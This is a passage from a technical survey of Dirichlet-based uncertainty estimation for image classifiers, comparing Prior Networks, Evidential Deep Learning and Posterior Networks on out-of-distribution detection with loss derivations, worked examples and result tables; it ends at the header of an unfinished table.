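This is true of the differential entropy h, but for ideal outputs it is hardly true of the total concentration α0 or the mutual information. An even split of ν = 100 among three classes gives the same total as a clear input, and a mutual information of 0.010 instead of 0.008. Real networks do not reach these ideals. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Nandy and colleagues, the α0 of a reverse-trained network detected misclassified images with an AUROC of 88.7 per cent, which would be near 50 if the total were the same for all familiar images. So in practice the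 total falls on difficult familiar images, and some of them could be mistaken for unfamiliar ones.

One solution is to train the classifier to output a Dirichlet with most of its mass near the corners of the simplex for inputs in the auxiliary set. For example, suppose the output for a difficult familiar input is (10, 10, 10). An unfamiliar input with the output (3, 3, 3) has about three times as much mutual information as the familiar input, and one with the output (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has about 25 times as much.

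The loss has no target Dirichlet. It combines cross-entropy with a separate term for the size of the raw scores z_k, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function:

- Labelled examples: −ln p_y − (λ_in/K) · Σ σ(z_k)
- Auxiliary examples: −(1/K) · Σ ln p_k − (λ_out/K) · Σ σ(z_k)

The cross-entropy part pushes the mean toward the correct class for labelled examples and toward an even split for auxiliary ones. As shown earlier, its derivatives with respect to the raw scores sum to zero, so it doesn't push their average up or down. The σ term raises the scores of labelled examples when λ_in is positive and lowers those of auxiliary examples below zero when λ_out is negative. Since α_k = e^(z_k), the parameters for auxiliary examples then fall below 1.

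Nandy and colleagues call this term a precision regulariser. They did not use α0 itself because it grows without limit and would overwhelm the classification part of the loss. In practice, using α0 also led to a loss that was not a valid number. The logistic function levels off, so pushing raw scores beyond about 5 or −5 gains little. Those scores correspond to parameters of 148 and 0.007. A ten-class output with every parameter at 0.007 has a mutual information of 2.2, close to the limit of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and an h of about −1,280.

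A detector for this network should use mutual information or total concentration because of how h behaves for parameters below 1. The next table gives AUROCs against TinyImageNet, in per cent. In the upper half, CIFAR-10 is the classification task and CIFAR-100 is the auxiliary set. The lower half swaps the two datasets.

| Labelled data | Training | α0 | Mutual information | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
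| CIFAR-10 | Reverse KL | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Regulariser, λ_out positive | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Regulariser, λ_out negative | 97.7 | 99.0 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Reverse KL | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Regulariser, λ_out positive | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Regulariser, λ_out negative | 94.5 | 94.5 | 38.1 |

When the Dirichlet outputs concentrate near the corners of the simplex, h ranks most unfamiliar images as more certain than familiar ones. Reversing the sign of h would raise the 6.0 to 94.0 but the 38.1 only to 61.9. It would not fully solve the problem, because confident predictions for familiar images also have a very low h when the parameters of the wrong classes fall below 1.

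In the CIFAR-10 network, mutual information beat α0 by 1.3 points. A plausible reason is that the network gave some familiar images a low α0 but a strongly peaked mean. As the previous section showed, a peaked mean keeps mutual information low whatever α0 is, so only a detector based on α0 would wrongly flag those images as unfamiliar.

The corner-heavy target contributes less than it appears to in the table. On CIFAR-100, Nandy and colleagues also trained a network with λ_out set to zero, so that the regulariser acted only on the labelled images. It reached 93.6 with mutual information, 0.9 points less than with the corner-heavy target. Without the regulariser on labelled images, a negative λ_out gave only 91.1. Most of the advantage over reverse training therefore came from combining cross-entropy with large scores for familiar images. The CIFAR-10 rows do not isolate the effect of the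 loss either, because the reverse-trained network needed a different optimiser and classified 90.6 per cent of the test images correctly, against 94.4 per cent for the corner-heavy one.

Reverse KL training can also be given a corner-heavy target, with each target parameter for the auxiliary images set to 0.1 instead of 1. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this lowered the AUROC of mutual information from 83.8 to 80.4. The loss is smallest at the target, but according to Nandy and colleagues, the networks often returned a mixture of parameters above and below 1, which resembled the output for a familiar image.

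They also proposed using h together with the highest class probability. They took the logarithm of −h, fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to the pair of scores for each group of images, and measured the KL divergence between the groups. For CIFAR-100 networks tested on TinyImageNet, the divergence between misclassified and unfamiliar images was 1.8 with a positive λ_out and 44.5 with a negative one. This increase is hard to interpret as better detection because the divergence depends on the scale of log(−h) and on how well a normal distribution fits the scores. The AUROC of mutual information was only 2.3 points higher for the network with a negative λ_out.

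### Dependence on the auxiliary set

In all these methods, the network learns what counts as unfamiliar from the auxiliary examples. In the formula α0 = K + ν · w, w compares the density of the labelled data with that of the auxiliary data, so the ideal total α0 is a rescaled measure of which dataset an input more likely came from. Where neither dataset has examples, w is undefined, and the output depends on how the network happens to generalise.

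Nandy and colleagues tested how well a plain two-class network could detect unfamiliar images after learning only to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it reached an AUROC of 99.0 per cent against TinyImageNet, the same as their best Dirichlet network. Against STL-10, whose photographs show mostly the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, it reached 93.7 per cent, compared with 85.3 for the Dirichlet network. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it reached only 84.8 per cent against TinyImageNet, compared with 94.5 for the Dirichlet network. Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar datasets reverses the two-class network's output, so it cannot rate the same photograph as unfamiliar in both arrangements. The Dirichlet network also has to learn the classes within the familiar data, which evidently helps in the harder arrangement, where that data is CIFAR-100.

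Outlier exposure also uses auxiliary images, training an ordinary softmax classifier to return equal class probabilities for them. This corresponds to setting both λ_in and λ_out to zero. In the same tests, outlier exposure scored 98.3 per cent using entropy with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and 91.2 with CIFAR-100. The reverse-trained Prior Networks scored 97.8 and 83.8 using mutual information, while the corner-heavy networks beat outlier exposure by 0.7 and 3.3 points. Comparisons with networks that saw no auxiliary images, such as those of 2018, therefore overstate what the Dirichlet output contributes.

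A detector trained with a poorly matched auxiliary set can perform worse than one trained without any. Malinin and Gales trained a network on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the auxiliary set, and used mutual information to detect unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 100.0 per cent for LSUN and 84.8 for SVHN, but only 57.8 for CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 50 and an ensemble trained without auxiliary images scored 76.5. Malinin and Gales attributed the failure to the limits of the classifier and to the choice of auxiliary data, and recommended a set that provides a better contrast.

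Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, applied the corner-heavy loss to retina photographs from a screening programme in Singapore. The detector's auxiliary set contained 25,000 everyday photographs and 1,200 retina photographs from another collection, released on Kaggle. They scored each image by mutual information and set the threshold so that the detector would flag 5 per cent of the Singapore test images.

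| Test images | Flagged by the detector (per cent) | Flagged by an ordinary classifier's entropy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (STL-10) | 100 | 0.3 |
| Retina, Kaggle (same source as the auxiliary images) | 90.9 | 1.2 |
| Retina, Messidor (source absent from training) | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Retina, Mayuri (source absent from training) | 21.4 | 6.1 |

After training with 1,200 Kaggle images, the detector flagged nine in ten new images from that collection, but only about one in five from Messidor and Mayuri, the two retina collections it had not seen. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent increased the share flagged to 30.8 per cent for Messidor and 34.7 for Mayuri, but the detector still accepted about two-thirds of these images as familiar. The shift in those collections also affected diagnosis. A classifier trained with the same loss, but with everyday photographs as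 its only auxiliary images, detected disease that needs referral with an AUROC of 92.9 per cent on the Singapore images, 91.0 on Messidor and 87.7 on Mayuri.

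## Learning evidence from labelled data alone

Evidential Deep Learning needs no auxiliary set. The networks of Sensoy and colleagues apply ReLU to the raw scores to get the evidence e_k, then set α_k = 1 + e_k. The total concentration α0 depends only on the loss for familiar data and on how the network generalises.

### The expected squared error

Let y_k be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The loss is the squared distance between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet. An average square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so each class contributes

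E[(y_k − π_k)²] = (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(α0 + 1)

The first term is the error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance derived earlier. For a fixed mean, only the variance depends on α0. It falls as α0 rises, so minimising it directly favours a larger total. Minimising the error also raises α0, but indirectly. No parameter can be below 1, so the network can bring the correct class's probability close to 1 only by adding evidence for that class.

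The table sums each term over three classes for an example of the first class.

| Output | α0 | Error term | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 60 | 0.667 | 0.011 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 12 | 0.042 | 0.022 |
| (98, 1, 1) | 100 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

Sensoy and colleagues proved that the variance term is always smaller than the error term, and took this to mean that the loss gives priority to fitting the labels. They also wrote that the loss shrinks the variance by adding evidence only when the evidence improves the fit. The first two rows contradict this second claim, because moving from (1, 1, 1) to (20, 20, 20) lowers the loss by 0.16 without improving the prediction.

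For a clear example, both terms of the loss shrink roughly in proportion to 1/α0². More evidence for the correct class therefore always lowers the loss, though by less and less, so the loss has no minimum at any finite α0.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

The second part of the loss discourages evidence for wrong classes. It resets the correct class's parameter to 1 and measures the KL divergence of the resulting Dirichlet from the flat Dirichlet. For an output of (20, 6, 1) labelled as the first class, the altered parameters are (1, 6, 1) and the penalty is 1.50. If the label is the second class, they are (20, 1, 1) and the penalty is 3.49. An output of (20, 1, 1) labelled as the first class has no penalty, and neither would (2000, 1, 1). An output of (20, 20, 20) has a penalty of 3.18, far more than its 0.16 reduction in squared error.

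The weight of the penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. Sensoy and colleagues phased it in because a strong penalty at the start could push misclassified examples to the flat Dirichlet before the network could learn to classify them.

The penalty was meant to shrink the total evidence to zero for examples the network cannot classify correctly. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, object that it pushes wrong-class evidence toward zero for every training example. A badly written 3 may resemble an 8, and some evidence for 8 would then be reasonable.

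In Chen and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the average wrong-class evidence for a test image from 49 units to 1.7. Evidence for the correct class also fell, from 1,123 units to 283, although the penalty does not act on it directly. Their explanation is that the loss depends on proportions, so with less evidence for the wrong classes, the network needs less for the correct one.

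### No training signal for unfamiliar inputs

Both parts of the loss are sums over labelled examples only, so a low α0 for an unfamiliar image is a result of generalisation. The hope is that the network learns to produce evidence from particular patterns that unfamiliar images lack. But some unfamiliar images will contain these patterns. For example, the letter O contains the same circle that counts as evidence for the digit 0.

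Training with the penalty reduced the average evidence that Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks produced for unfamiliar images from 471 units to 29. The penalty evidently makes a network produce less evidence in general, including for inputs it never saw in training. But 29 units over ten classes corresponds to a vacuity of about 0.26, and the ideal for such images is 1.

### The results of 2018

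The original experiments looked promising. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated the handwritten 1 described at the start, their evidential network's class probabilities dropped sharply and its vacuity rose after about 50 degrees.

A LeNet trained on MNIST was tested on unfamiliar data from notMNIST, which contains images of letters. A larger version trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was tested on the other five. In both tests, the evidential network's predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on familiar images was competitive, at 99.3 per cent on MNIST and 83 per cent on the five CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 76 per cent for the ordinary softmax network on those five classes.

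These tests provide little evidence about how well α0 detects unfamiliar images. To compare all methods on the same measure, Sensoy and colleagues scored those images by the entropy of the mean prediction, which is the same whether evidence is missing or evenly divided. The plots also show only unfamiliar images, so a network that gave high entropy to everything would look just as good. A separate plot partly addresses this by showing that accuracy on familiar images rose toward 100 per cent as the network rejected more of the predictions with high vacuity.

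The method did not carry over easily to harder problems. In 2023 Pandey and Yu trained a network with ReLU and the squared-error loss on CIFAR-100 and got a test accuracy of 36 per cent, almost 40 points below a standard softmax network.

### Training examples without a gradient

Pandey and Yu traced the problem to what they call the zero-evidence region. Training changes a raw score z_k by an amount proportional to the gradient

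∂L/∂z_k = (∂L/∂α_k) · (de_k/dz_k)

The last factor is the slope of the function that turns raw scores into evidence:

- For ReLU it is 1 when the score is positive and 0 when it is negative.
- For softplus it is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
- For the exponential it is e^z, which is the evidence itself.

In all three cases the slope goes to zero as the evidence does, so an example for which the network outputs no evidence produces no gradient, whatever its label.

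If a three-class network gives a training image raw scores of (−5, −5, −5), the derivative of the logarithmic loss log α0 − log α_y with respect to the correct class's parameter is about −0.67, which pushes strongly toward more evidence. The gradient for that class's raw score is this derivative multiplied by the slope of the activation function. The slope is 0 for ReLU, so the gradient is 0. For softplus or the exponential, the slope is about 0.0067 and the gradient about −0.0045. A softmax network with the same scores and cross-entropy loss would have a gradient of about −0.67.

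Zero evidence is also what an evidential network should output for an unfamiliar input. Early in training, a difficult example may well look unfamiliar. If the network then gives it zero evidence, its label no longer has any effect. Training on other examples can still raise its evidence, because all examples share the same weights, but this does not always happen. Pandey and Yu trained LeNet, without its dropout layers, on four MNIST images, using ReLU and the squared error without the penalty. Within a few iterations the network gave two of the images zero evidence, and it still did after 100 iterations. Its accuracy on the four training images stayed at 50 per cent, while a softmax network reached 100 per cent.

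The penalty cannot help such examples because it never adds evidence for the correct class. It removes evidence for the other classes, which moves more examples toward the zero-evidence region. Pandey and Yu trained networks on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with the logarithmic loss and the penalty at full weight, then counted the training images with a vacuity of at least 0.99. All 50,000 images met that threshold with ReLU, compared with 97 per cent with the exponential and 59 per cent with softplus.

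The last two figures weaken their claim that the exponential has the smallest zero-evidence region. They base this claim on its slope, which exceeds that of softplus by a factor of 1 + e^z. But that factor is 2 at a score of 0 and only 1.007 at −5, so the advantage nearly disappears at strongly negative scores, where it would matter most. The exponential was still more accurate than softplus on CIFAR-100 under the logarithmic loss, at 76.1 against 74.5 per cent.

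The choice of loss also affects learning. Pandey and Yu point out that the squared error can never exceed 2, however wrong the prediction. This weakens its gradient when there are many classes. At the flat Dirichlet with 100 classes, the derivative with respect to the correct class's parameter is −0.99 for the logarithmic loss and −0.02 for the squared error, which is the original loss. The squared error's gradient is thus about fifty times smaller at the point where learning is most needed, before the slope reduces it further.

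### Rewarding evidence for the correct class

Pandey and Yu's remedy was to add the term −u · log e_y to the loss, where u is the vacuity and e_y is the evidence for the correct class. When evidence is the exponential of the raw score, log e_y equals the raw score z_y. Training treats u as a constant, so the term's gradient with respect to z_y is −u. This gradient is −1 when there is no evidence and approaches zero as evidence accumulates.

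In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, a December 2025 preprint, Pandey, Choi and Yu extend the idea to other activation functions. They write the term as −u · z_y and apply it only while z_y is negative, which gives even a ReLU network a gradient. They also propose a function equal to e^z for negative scores and z + 1 for positive ones. It keeps the exponential's slope at low evidence but grows only linearly at high scores.

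How much the term helps depends on how badly training was going without it:

| Task and training | Accuracy without the term (per cent) | Accuracy with it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, exponential, squared error (2023) | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100, exponential, logarithmic loss (2023) | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, exponential, logarithmic loss (2025) | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100 with five labelled images per class, exponential (2025) | 49.1 | 77.0 |

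With the logarithmic loss and a full training set, replacing ReLU solves most of the problem. The extra term brings large gains with the original squared error, with very few labels, or when the penalty is strong. Pandey and colleagues report that, at full penalty weight, the accuracy of an ordinary evidential network on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.3 per cent, while the network with the extra term stayed at about 70 per cent.

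The collapsed network nevertheless had an expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of only 1.6 per cent, against 26.4 per cent for the working one. A plausible reason is that a flat prediction over 100 classes gives each class a confidence of 1 per cent and is right about 1 per cent of the time, so it is well calibrated even though it does not help identify the class. The working network was heavily underconfident, a problem that Pandey and colleagues leave open.

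The extra term adds evidence for labelled examples but gives the network no information about unfamiliar ones. In the 2023 experiments, it lowered the average vacuity of CIFAR-100 test images from 0.32 to 0.27 and of SVHN images from 0.77 to 0.76. The AUROC of vacuity rose only from 88.0 to 88.3 per cent. The highest class probability of a softmax network had an AUROC of 86.7 per cent.

In 2025 Pandey and colleagues reported a much larger gain with five labelled images per class, from 63.3 to 88.2 per cent. They scored the images by 1 minus the highest class probability, so the gain is not evidence that α0 or h improved. The same change also raised accuracy by 28 points, and a classifier that has learned its classes should be better at detection by that score anyway.

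### Weighting the loss by Fisher information

Another criticism of the original loss is that it treats all wrong classes alike. If a handwritten 4 looks like a 9, its label is still 4, so the squared error penalises evidence for 9 even though the image supports it. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) reduces this penalty by multiplying class k's term in the squared error by ψ′(α_k), where ψ′ is the trigamma function.

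The weight comes from the Dirichlet's Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information a set of class probabilities drawn from the distribution gives about its parameters. The diagonal entries are ψ′(α_k) − ψ′(α0), and all the others are −ψ′(α0). When the matrix weights the squared error, the ψ′(α0) terms cancel because the differences y_k − π_k sum to zero.

A class's weight falls as its evidence grows, from 1.645 with no evidence to 0.095 with ten units. If the network outputs (11, 11, 1) for the ambiguous 4, an error on the 9 counts about a seventeenth as much as it would for a class with no evidence. The network can then keep evidence for both digits, so α0 can stay high for a familiar but ambiguous image.

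With this weighting, a network could also lower the loss by adding evidence just to shrink the weights. The paper therefore adds a second term, −c · log|I|, where |I| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and c is a constant. The value of −log|I| is −0.2 for (1, 1, 1), 10.2 for (10, 10, 10) and 19.5 for (100, 100, 100), so the term penalises a large total.

With this added term, the combined loss for a clear three-class example, with evidence only for the correct class, has a minimum at a finite α0, unlike the original loss. The minimum is at an α0 of about 25 if c is 0.01 and about 80 if c is 0.001. The choice of c therefore sets the ideal total for clear examples, and the number of training examples does not affect it.

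The paper reports AUPR, averaged over five training runs, with familiar images as the positive class. The next table gives the results as percentages for α0 and for the highest class probability. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and FashionMNIST contains small images of clothing.

| Task | α0, original | α0, Fisher | Highest probability, original | Highest probability, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
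| MNIST against KMNIST | 96.3 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 79.1 | 83.0 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 85.4 |

The gains are consistent, but the largest, 3.8 points on SVHN, is about the size of the original method's standard deviation between runs (3.7 points). The highest class probability improved as much as α0 did and detects unfamiliar images about equally well. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.6 to 89.2 per cent, so the new loss seems to have improved the classifier overall rather than α0 in particular.

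The effect on α0 is clearer with few labels. In five-class tests on a subset of ImageNet, AUPR against photographs of birds rose from 65.4 to 74.8 per cent with one labelled image per class, and from 76.5 to 82.5 per cent with five. With five images per class, the weighting alone reached 81.8 per cent and the determinant term alone 79.7 per cent, so the weighting accounts for most of the gain.

The paper also plots the distribution of h for MNIST and FashionMNIST images. Under the new loss, this distribution peaks more sharply at low h for familiar images and at high h for unfamiliar ones, and fewer familiar images have high h.

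### A smaller prior and a simpler loss

Chen and colleagues went the other way and removed parts of the loss. Their first version, R-EDL, presented in 2024, made the weight of the prior adjustable and dropped the variance term. Its successor Re-EDL, from October 2024, also drops the KL penalty. Write β for the prior parameter that every class receives. Then

α_k = e_k + β and L = Σ (y_k − p_k)²

They argue that fixing β at 1 gives the prior too much weight when there are many classes. With 100 classes and 100 units of evidence, all for one class, the predicted probability of that class is 101/200, or about 0.5. With β = 0.1, it is 100.1/110, or 0.91. They drop the variance term because it is smallest when the Dirichlet shrinks to a single point, so minimizing it keeps pushing the evidence up and encourages overconfidence.

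The remaining loss depends only on the mean, so, like cross-entropy, it does not determine the total concentration beyond the minimum that the prior imposes. That minimum is proportional to β. In the earlier example of a ten-class network and a probability of 0.99, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 lowers the minimum from 900 to 90. Multiplying both the evidence and β by ten would leave the mean, the vacuity and the loss unchanged, so β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the network's evidence. The value of β still matters in practice because softplus, which Re-EDL uses, favours some scales over others. For example, it turns a raw score of 0 into 0.69 units of evidence.

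The change is risky for differential entropy, because when β is below 1, an input without any evidence gets a Dirichlet with most of its mass near the corners. For ten classes and β = 0.1, its h is −66.1. If the network instead finds one unit of evidence for each class, every parameter is 1.1 and h is −12.8. A detector that flags high values of h would therefore rate the input with no evidence as much more certain than the other. Vacuity, now Kβ/α0, still ranks them correctly.

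Chen and colleagues tested the penalty with both losses on CIFAR-10:

| Loss | KL penalty | Evidence for unfamiliar images | Accuracy (per cent) | OOD detection (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 29 | 88.5 | 82.3 |
| Original | No | 471 | 90.2 | 84.5 |
| Relaxed | Yes | 10 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Relaxed | No (Re-EDL) | 302 | 90.1 | 85.5 |

Re-EDL improves detection by 3.1 points over the original method. Dropping the penalty from the original loss accounts for 2.2 points, and changing the prior and removing the variance term add the other 1.0 (figures are rounded). Yet Re-EDL gives unfamiliar images ten times as much evidence as the original method does. Detection depends on the order of the scores, which can improve even as every total moves further from the number of relevant observations.

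Pandey and colleagues, by contrast, consider the penalty essential for reliable uncertainty. They modified CodeFormer, a system that restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing each piece from 1,024 learned codes. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed in a narrow range near zero, even for wrong choices. With a penalty weight of 0.01, choices with lower vacuity were more often correct. Chen and colleagues themselves found that the penalty helps on noisy test images.

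Chen and colleagues measured how well the scores rank images in a ten-class problem, whereas Pandey and colleagues looked at whether vacuity takes useful values in a problem with 1,000 classes. Someone who needs a fixed threshold for vacuity has more reason to keep the penalty than someone who only needs a ranking, but then needs to check for training examples that the penalty pushes into the zero-evidence region.

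## Setting the concentration by the density of training data

In Evidential Deep Learning, the total concentration α0 for unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network generalises, and Prior Networks control it only near their auxiliary examples. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) point out in *Posterior Network* that a network that outputs the parameters α_k directly, as both methods do, can return any positive values where it has no training data, including very large ones. Its total evidence over all possible inputs is unlimited and can far exceed the number of training examples.

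An extreme test showed that α0 can be highest where the network has no training data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 were tested on SVHN images with values between 0 and 255. For a small Prior Network trained with the reverse loss and random noise as its auxiliary set, the AUPR of α0 was 17.8 per cent, with familiar images as the positive class. If the test used 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and all 26,032 images in SVHN's test set, guessing would give about 32 per cent, and ranking every SVHN image above every CIFAR-10 image would give 17.8 per cent. So it seems that practically every SVHN image had a higher α0 than every CIFAR-10 image. A simple check of the pixel values would catch such inputs.

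### From features to evidence

A Posterior Network computes its Dirichlet parameters in three steps:

1. An encoder, which can be any standard image network, turns the input into a short feature vector v, by default of six numbers.
2. For each class k, a normalising flow estimates p(v | k), the density of that class's training examples at v.
3. The network multiplies this density by N_k, the number of training examples in class k, and adds 1 for the flat prior.

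The result is

α_k = 1 + N_k · p(v | k)

A normalising flow starts from a simple density, such as a normal distribution, and applies a series of invertible transformations. Where a transformation stretches the space, the density falls in proportion, so it still integrates to 1 and has an exact value at every point. The default flow has six transformations, each of which expands or contracts the space around a centre. It adds 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million in VGG16, one of the encoders.

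Because each density integrates to 1, the evidence integrates over the feature space to N, the size of the training set, so raising it in one region lowers it elsewhere. Where all the densities are zero, every parameter is 1 and α0 falls to K.

Fitting a density directly to the pixels would avoid the encoder, but Charpentier and colleagues note that earlier models of this kind could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

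### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes with 1,000 training examples each, and the encoder produces two features. The classes have normal densities centred at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The density of a class at its centre is 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159, which multiplied by 1,000 examples gives 159 units of evidence.

| Feature vector | Evidence for the three classes | α0 | Highest class probability | h |
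|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the centre of class 1 | 159.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 162.3 | 0.99 | −8.1 |
| (2, 0), halfway between classes 1 and 2 | 21.5, 21.5, 0.01 | 46.1 | 0.49 | −4.0 |
| (−4, 0), away from all classes | 0.05, 0, 0 | 3.05 | 0.35 | −0.69 |

The ambiguous input has a lower α0 than the clear one because few training examples lie between the two clusters. If classes 1 and 2 shared one cluster, each class would have 159 units of evidence at the cluster's centre, and α0 would be 321. α0 therefore depends on the density of training examples around the input, regardless of their class.

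The evidence N_k · p(v | k) is a number of examples per unit of volume, not a true count, so it depends on the scale of the feature space. In this example, if the encoder halved the standard deviation of every cluster, the evidence at a centre would rise from 159 to 637 without any new data.

### The entropy reward

The loss for an example of class y has two parts:

L = E[−ln π_y] − λ · h = ψ(α0) − ψ(α_y) − λ · h

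The first part is cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet, and the second rewards a high differential entropy. (The paper's appendix prints the first part with the opposite sign, which would reward wrong predictions.)

For a three-class output (1 + n, 1, 1) on an example of the first class, the first part of the loss is 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2). More evidence always lowers this part, but it also lowers h and so reduces the reward. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives exactly n = 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, the best output has 100 units of evidence and an h of −7.3. With the λ = 0.00001 that Charpentier and colleagues used, it has 100,000 units and an h of −21.0. The optimum does not depend on the number of training examples, because the encoder can change the evidence by packing the features more or less tightly.

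The reward therefore raises h for familiar inputs, the only ones in the training set. On its own, this would narrow the gap in h between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Prior Networks maximise h on auxiliary examples. A Posterior Network trains without such examples, so a high h for an unfamiliar input has to come from a low density.

### Results of Posterior Networks

The 2020 experiments used two datasets of measurements as well as image datasets. Segment describes small regions of photographs in seven classes, and Sensorless Drive contains readings of motor currents in 11 classes. One class of Segment and two of Sensorless Drive were left out of training and used as unfamiliar data. The table gives AUPR in per cent, with familiar data as the positive class. The score is α0 for the Dirichlet networks and the inverse variance of the predictions for an ensemble of ten. The Prior Networks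 used the reverse loss, with random noise as auxiliary data.

| Test | Posterior Network | Ensemble | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment, left-out class | 98.1 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Sensorless Drive, left-out classes | 88.7 | 50.6 | 38.1 |
| MNIST against KMNIST | 94.6 | 96.5 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 75.6 | 75.1 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-10 against out-of-range SVHN | 92.1 | 24.4 | 51.3 |

The gains were large on the measurements and on out-of-range images. On ordinary images, the Posterior Network did about as well as the ensemble with only one network. When the score was the highest class probability, the ensemble did better against SVHN, 80.1 per cent to 76.0. The Prior Network was held back by random noise, a weak auxiliary set, and its result against SVHN rose from 55.4 to 73.4 when CIFAR-100 replaced the noise.

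On Segment, removing the flows but keeping the same loss cut the AUPR of α0 from 98.1 to 35.5 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 96.5 to 93.1 per cent. Keeping the flows but training with ordinary cross-entropy still gave an AUPR of 95.9 per cent. Nearly all the benefit on this dataset therefore came from the density rather than the loss.

### One flow for all classes

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replaced the separate flows with a single one for the whole training set. The flow determines the amount of evidence, and a linear layer followed by a softmax determines how to divide it. If q_k is the softmax probability of class k, then

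α_k = 1 + n · q_k and n = C · p(v)

where C is a constant that grows with the number of features. A feature vector with n = 50 and q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives the parameters (41, 6, 6) and a total of 53. (The original papers are clear that the 2020 design has one flow per class and the 2021 design one in all. A table by Shen and colleagues swaps the two, although their appendix has them right.)

The constant C replaces the class counts N_k, so the evidence resembles a count even less than before, but the change lets the same design work for tasks other than classification. The encoder and flow stay the same, and the output becomes a distribution over the parameters of a normal distribution for continuous quantities, or of a Poisson distribution for counts.

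Charpentier and colleagues also proved that the evidence vanishes far from the training data. A ReLU encoder divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. An input moving outward in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region, and for almost every direction its feature vector then grows without bound. A density with bounded derivatives must fall to zero along such a path. This result avoids the failure in Elflein's counterexample, where α0 was highest for the most remote points, but like his remedy, the guarantee holds only in the limit.

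The single flow had mixed results. The next table gives AUPR in per cent. The score is the evidence, except for the ensemble, where it is the variance of the predictions. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Test | One flow | One flow per class | Ensemble of ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive, left-out classes | 79.5 | 92.6 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 77.8 | 79.2 | 82.5 |
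| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 76.9 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-10 against out-of-range SVHN | 94.9 | 92.3 | 89.2 |

Using one flow lowered the score by 13 points on Sensorless Drive and made little difference on images. Combining several Natural Posterior Networks worked better, reaching 83.2 per cent against SVHN and 82.1 per cent against CelebA. The combination adds up the networks' evidence, so an input to which they all assign little evidence keeps an almost flat Dirichlet. This may improve the ranking, but it treats each network as a source of new observations when all of them learned from the same data, so the total again overstates the number of observations.

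### Scaling the raw scores by density

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, bring in the density only after training. They train an evidential network with the original squared-error loss and its penalty, but set α_k = e^(z_k) and drop the added 1. Then they fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and add these together, weighted by class size, to get a density for any new input. They rescale the logarithm of that density to a number s, which is 0 at the lowest value found in the training set and 1 at the highest. Anything outside this range counts as 0 or 1. The final parameters are

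α_k = e^(s · z_k)

At s = 1 the output is unchanged, and at s = 0 every parameter is 1. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 1/s would give the same mean prediction, so the class probabilities become more even as the density falls.

Every input with a density below the training minimum gets the flat Dirichlet, so neither α0 nor h can be used to rank these inputs. The minimum also depends on a single training example, so one very atypical image could lower it enough to give many unfamiliar inputs an s above 0.

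A lower density does not always mean a lower α0 either. Suppose a ten-class network has a raw score of 5 for one class and −3 for each of the other nine. Then α0 falls from 148.9 at s = 1 to 14.2 at s = 0.5 and 7.7 at s = 0.25, but rises to 10 at s = 0. Judged by α0, an input at s = 0.25 would therefore seem more unfamiliar than one at s = 0. Differential entropy avoids this error because the Dirichlet is flat at s = 0, and the flat Dirichlet has the highest possible h. The error may be rare in practice, since the penalty pulls the parameters of wrong classes toward 1 and their raw scores toward 0.

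Yoon and Kim report the following AUPRs for α0, in per cent, averaged over five runs, with familiar images as the positive class. They took the figures for the other two methods from earlier papers.

| Test | Posterior Network | Fisher-weighted evidential network | Density-aware network |
|---|---|---|---|
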